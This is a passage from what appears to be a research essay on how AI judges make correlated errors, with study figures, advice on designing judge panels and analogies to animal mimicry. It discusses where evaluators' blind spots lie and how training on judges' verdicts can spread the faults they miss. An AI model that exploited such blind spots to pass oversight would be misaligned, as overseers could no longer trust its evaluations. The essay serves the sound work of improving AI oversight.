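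Agreement between judges can be especially misleading when nobody yet knows the right answer. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real outcomes.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

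Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and could mislead unrelated models. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company.

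In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models from other developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers from the RewardBench benchmark. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

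Wrong labels could explain a good part of that correlation. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes on 4% of items, and the benchmark's label is wrong on another 4%. All three will usually seem to err on the mislabelled items, which by itself produces a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the result for their ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad labels made little difference. Rechecking the items that all three leading models got "wrong" would show how many were real mistakes.

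On a second dataset, about safety, the same three models were right only 71% of the time and their error correlation was 0.60. A few bad labels can't explain that many errors. The models might share a real weakness, or they might all apply a standard of safety that differs from the one used to label the data.

Shared mistakes can also distort scores. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake, and underrated more accurate models. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small model had scored 41% and Llama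 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish that the similarity caused the higher marks.

### Choosing a better panel

Using judges from different companies does little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's study, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

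Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%. In panels of five or seven models, Li and colleagues replaced up to two strong but redundant members with weaker ones. This raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and they needed the correct answers to choose the replacements.

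Panels sometimes do better than their best member. *GPBam* (2026) reports that in earlier work on German exam scripts, three models together agreed with expert markers better than the best of the three did alone, when all had the full grading context. The benefit also depends on what is being judged. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), two model judges were enough to come within the range of human raters on how well an answer did its task, but on more subjective criteria no number of the tested judges would have been enough.

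The hospital can check its own panel by counting the faults it has already planted that all the judges missed, and looking at what those faults have in common. If most are omissions, another judge of the same kind probably won't help, but a program that lists every drug reaction in the record might.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers often train a model on its judges' verdicts, which can make the faults those judges miss more common. Most experimenters don't train a robot on an animal's responses, so natural mimicry is a better comparison here than robotics. Predators eat the hoverflies they recognise as harmless and leave the others to breed. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes imperfect mimicry as exploiting predators' limited time and existing biases. But predators also learn and evolve, while a developer may use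 the same judge throughout training. Developers would be sensible to keep some judges and some planted faults entirely out of training.

A bad judge can also make a model's answers worse without any training. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%.

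A rattlesnake has a sense organ that a gopher snake lacks, but two language models given the same summary receive the same text. They have probably also learned from much of the same material, so there is less reason to expect one to notice what the other misses. People may differ more. Kohli estimates that ten human answers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That probably overstates how independent people's answers are, because Kohli drew the answers at random from everyone's responses to each question, which removes any habits that a person carries from one question to the next. A closer equivalent of a second species would be a judge with access to different information, such as one that can run the code or phone the patient.

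Evaluators can also give an AI judge instructions and tools, whereas experimenters can't instruct a gopher snake to attend to heat. This makes an AI judge's blind spots easier to fix, but it also means that any finding about them applies only to the model, prompt and tools tested. Instructions don't replace missing information. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating the requirements mainly reduced false alarms, while the improvement in finding errors came entirely from giving the judge the source.

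A more basic difference is that most evaluators care about quality rather than resemblance. Experiments with predators are closer to AI evaluation in this respect than experiments with social robots. The great tits that sorted printed insects were looking for mealworms in dishes, and resemblance to a wasp mattered only because it predicted an empty dish. But those birds had to learn only one kind of wasp, whereas a record has many good summaries.

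Treating one good summary as the standard can make a judge less precise. Kumar and colleagues measured precision, the share of a judge's complaints that pointed to real errors. Showing the judge a news article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may have mistaken harmless differences from the reference for errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

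The animal evidence is often limited. The printed-insect experiments tested only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders. *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* notes that biologists and roboticists rarely study swarms together, and that when they do, they typically use one robot or very few. *Beyond Bio-Inspired Robotics* mentions inconsistent results and the difficulty of making a stimulus trigger the desired response. Researchers may keep adjusting a replica until it works and publish only that version, and it is unclear how many failures go unreported.

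This would be a serious problem for anyone who used animal results to estimate how often AI judges miss faults. The procedure takes only its test design from ethology, and the error rates have to come from testing AI judges. Even if the squirrel experiment turned out to be a fluke, a program that compares only doses would still miss the antibiotic reaction.
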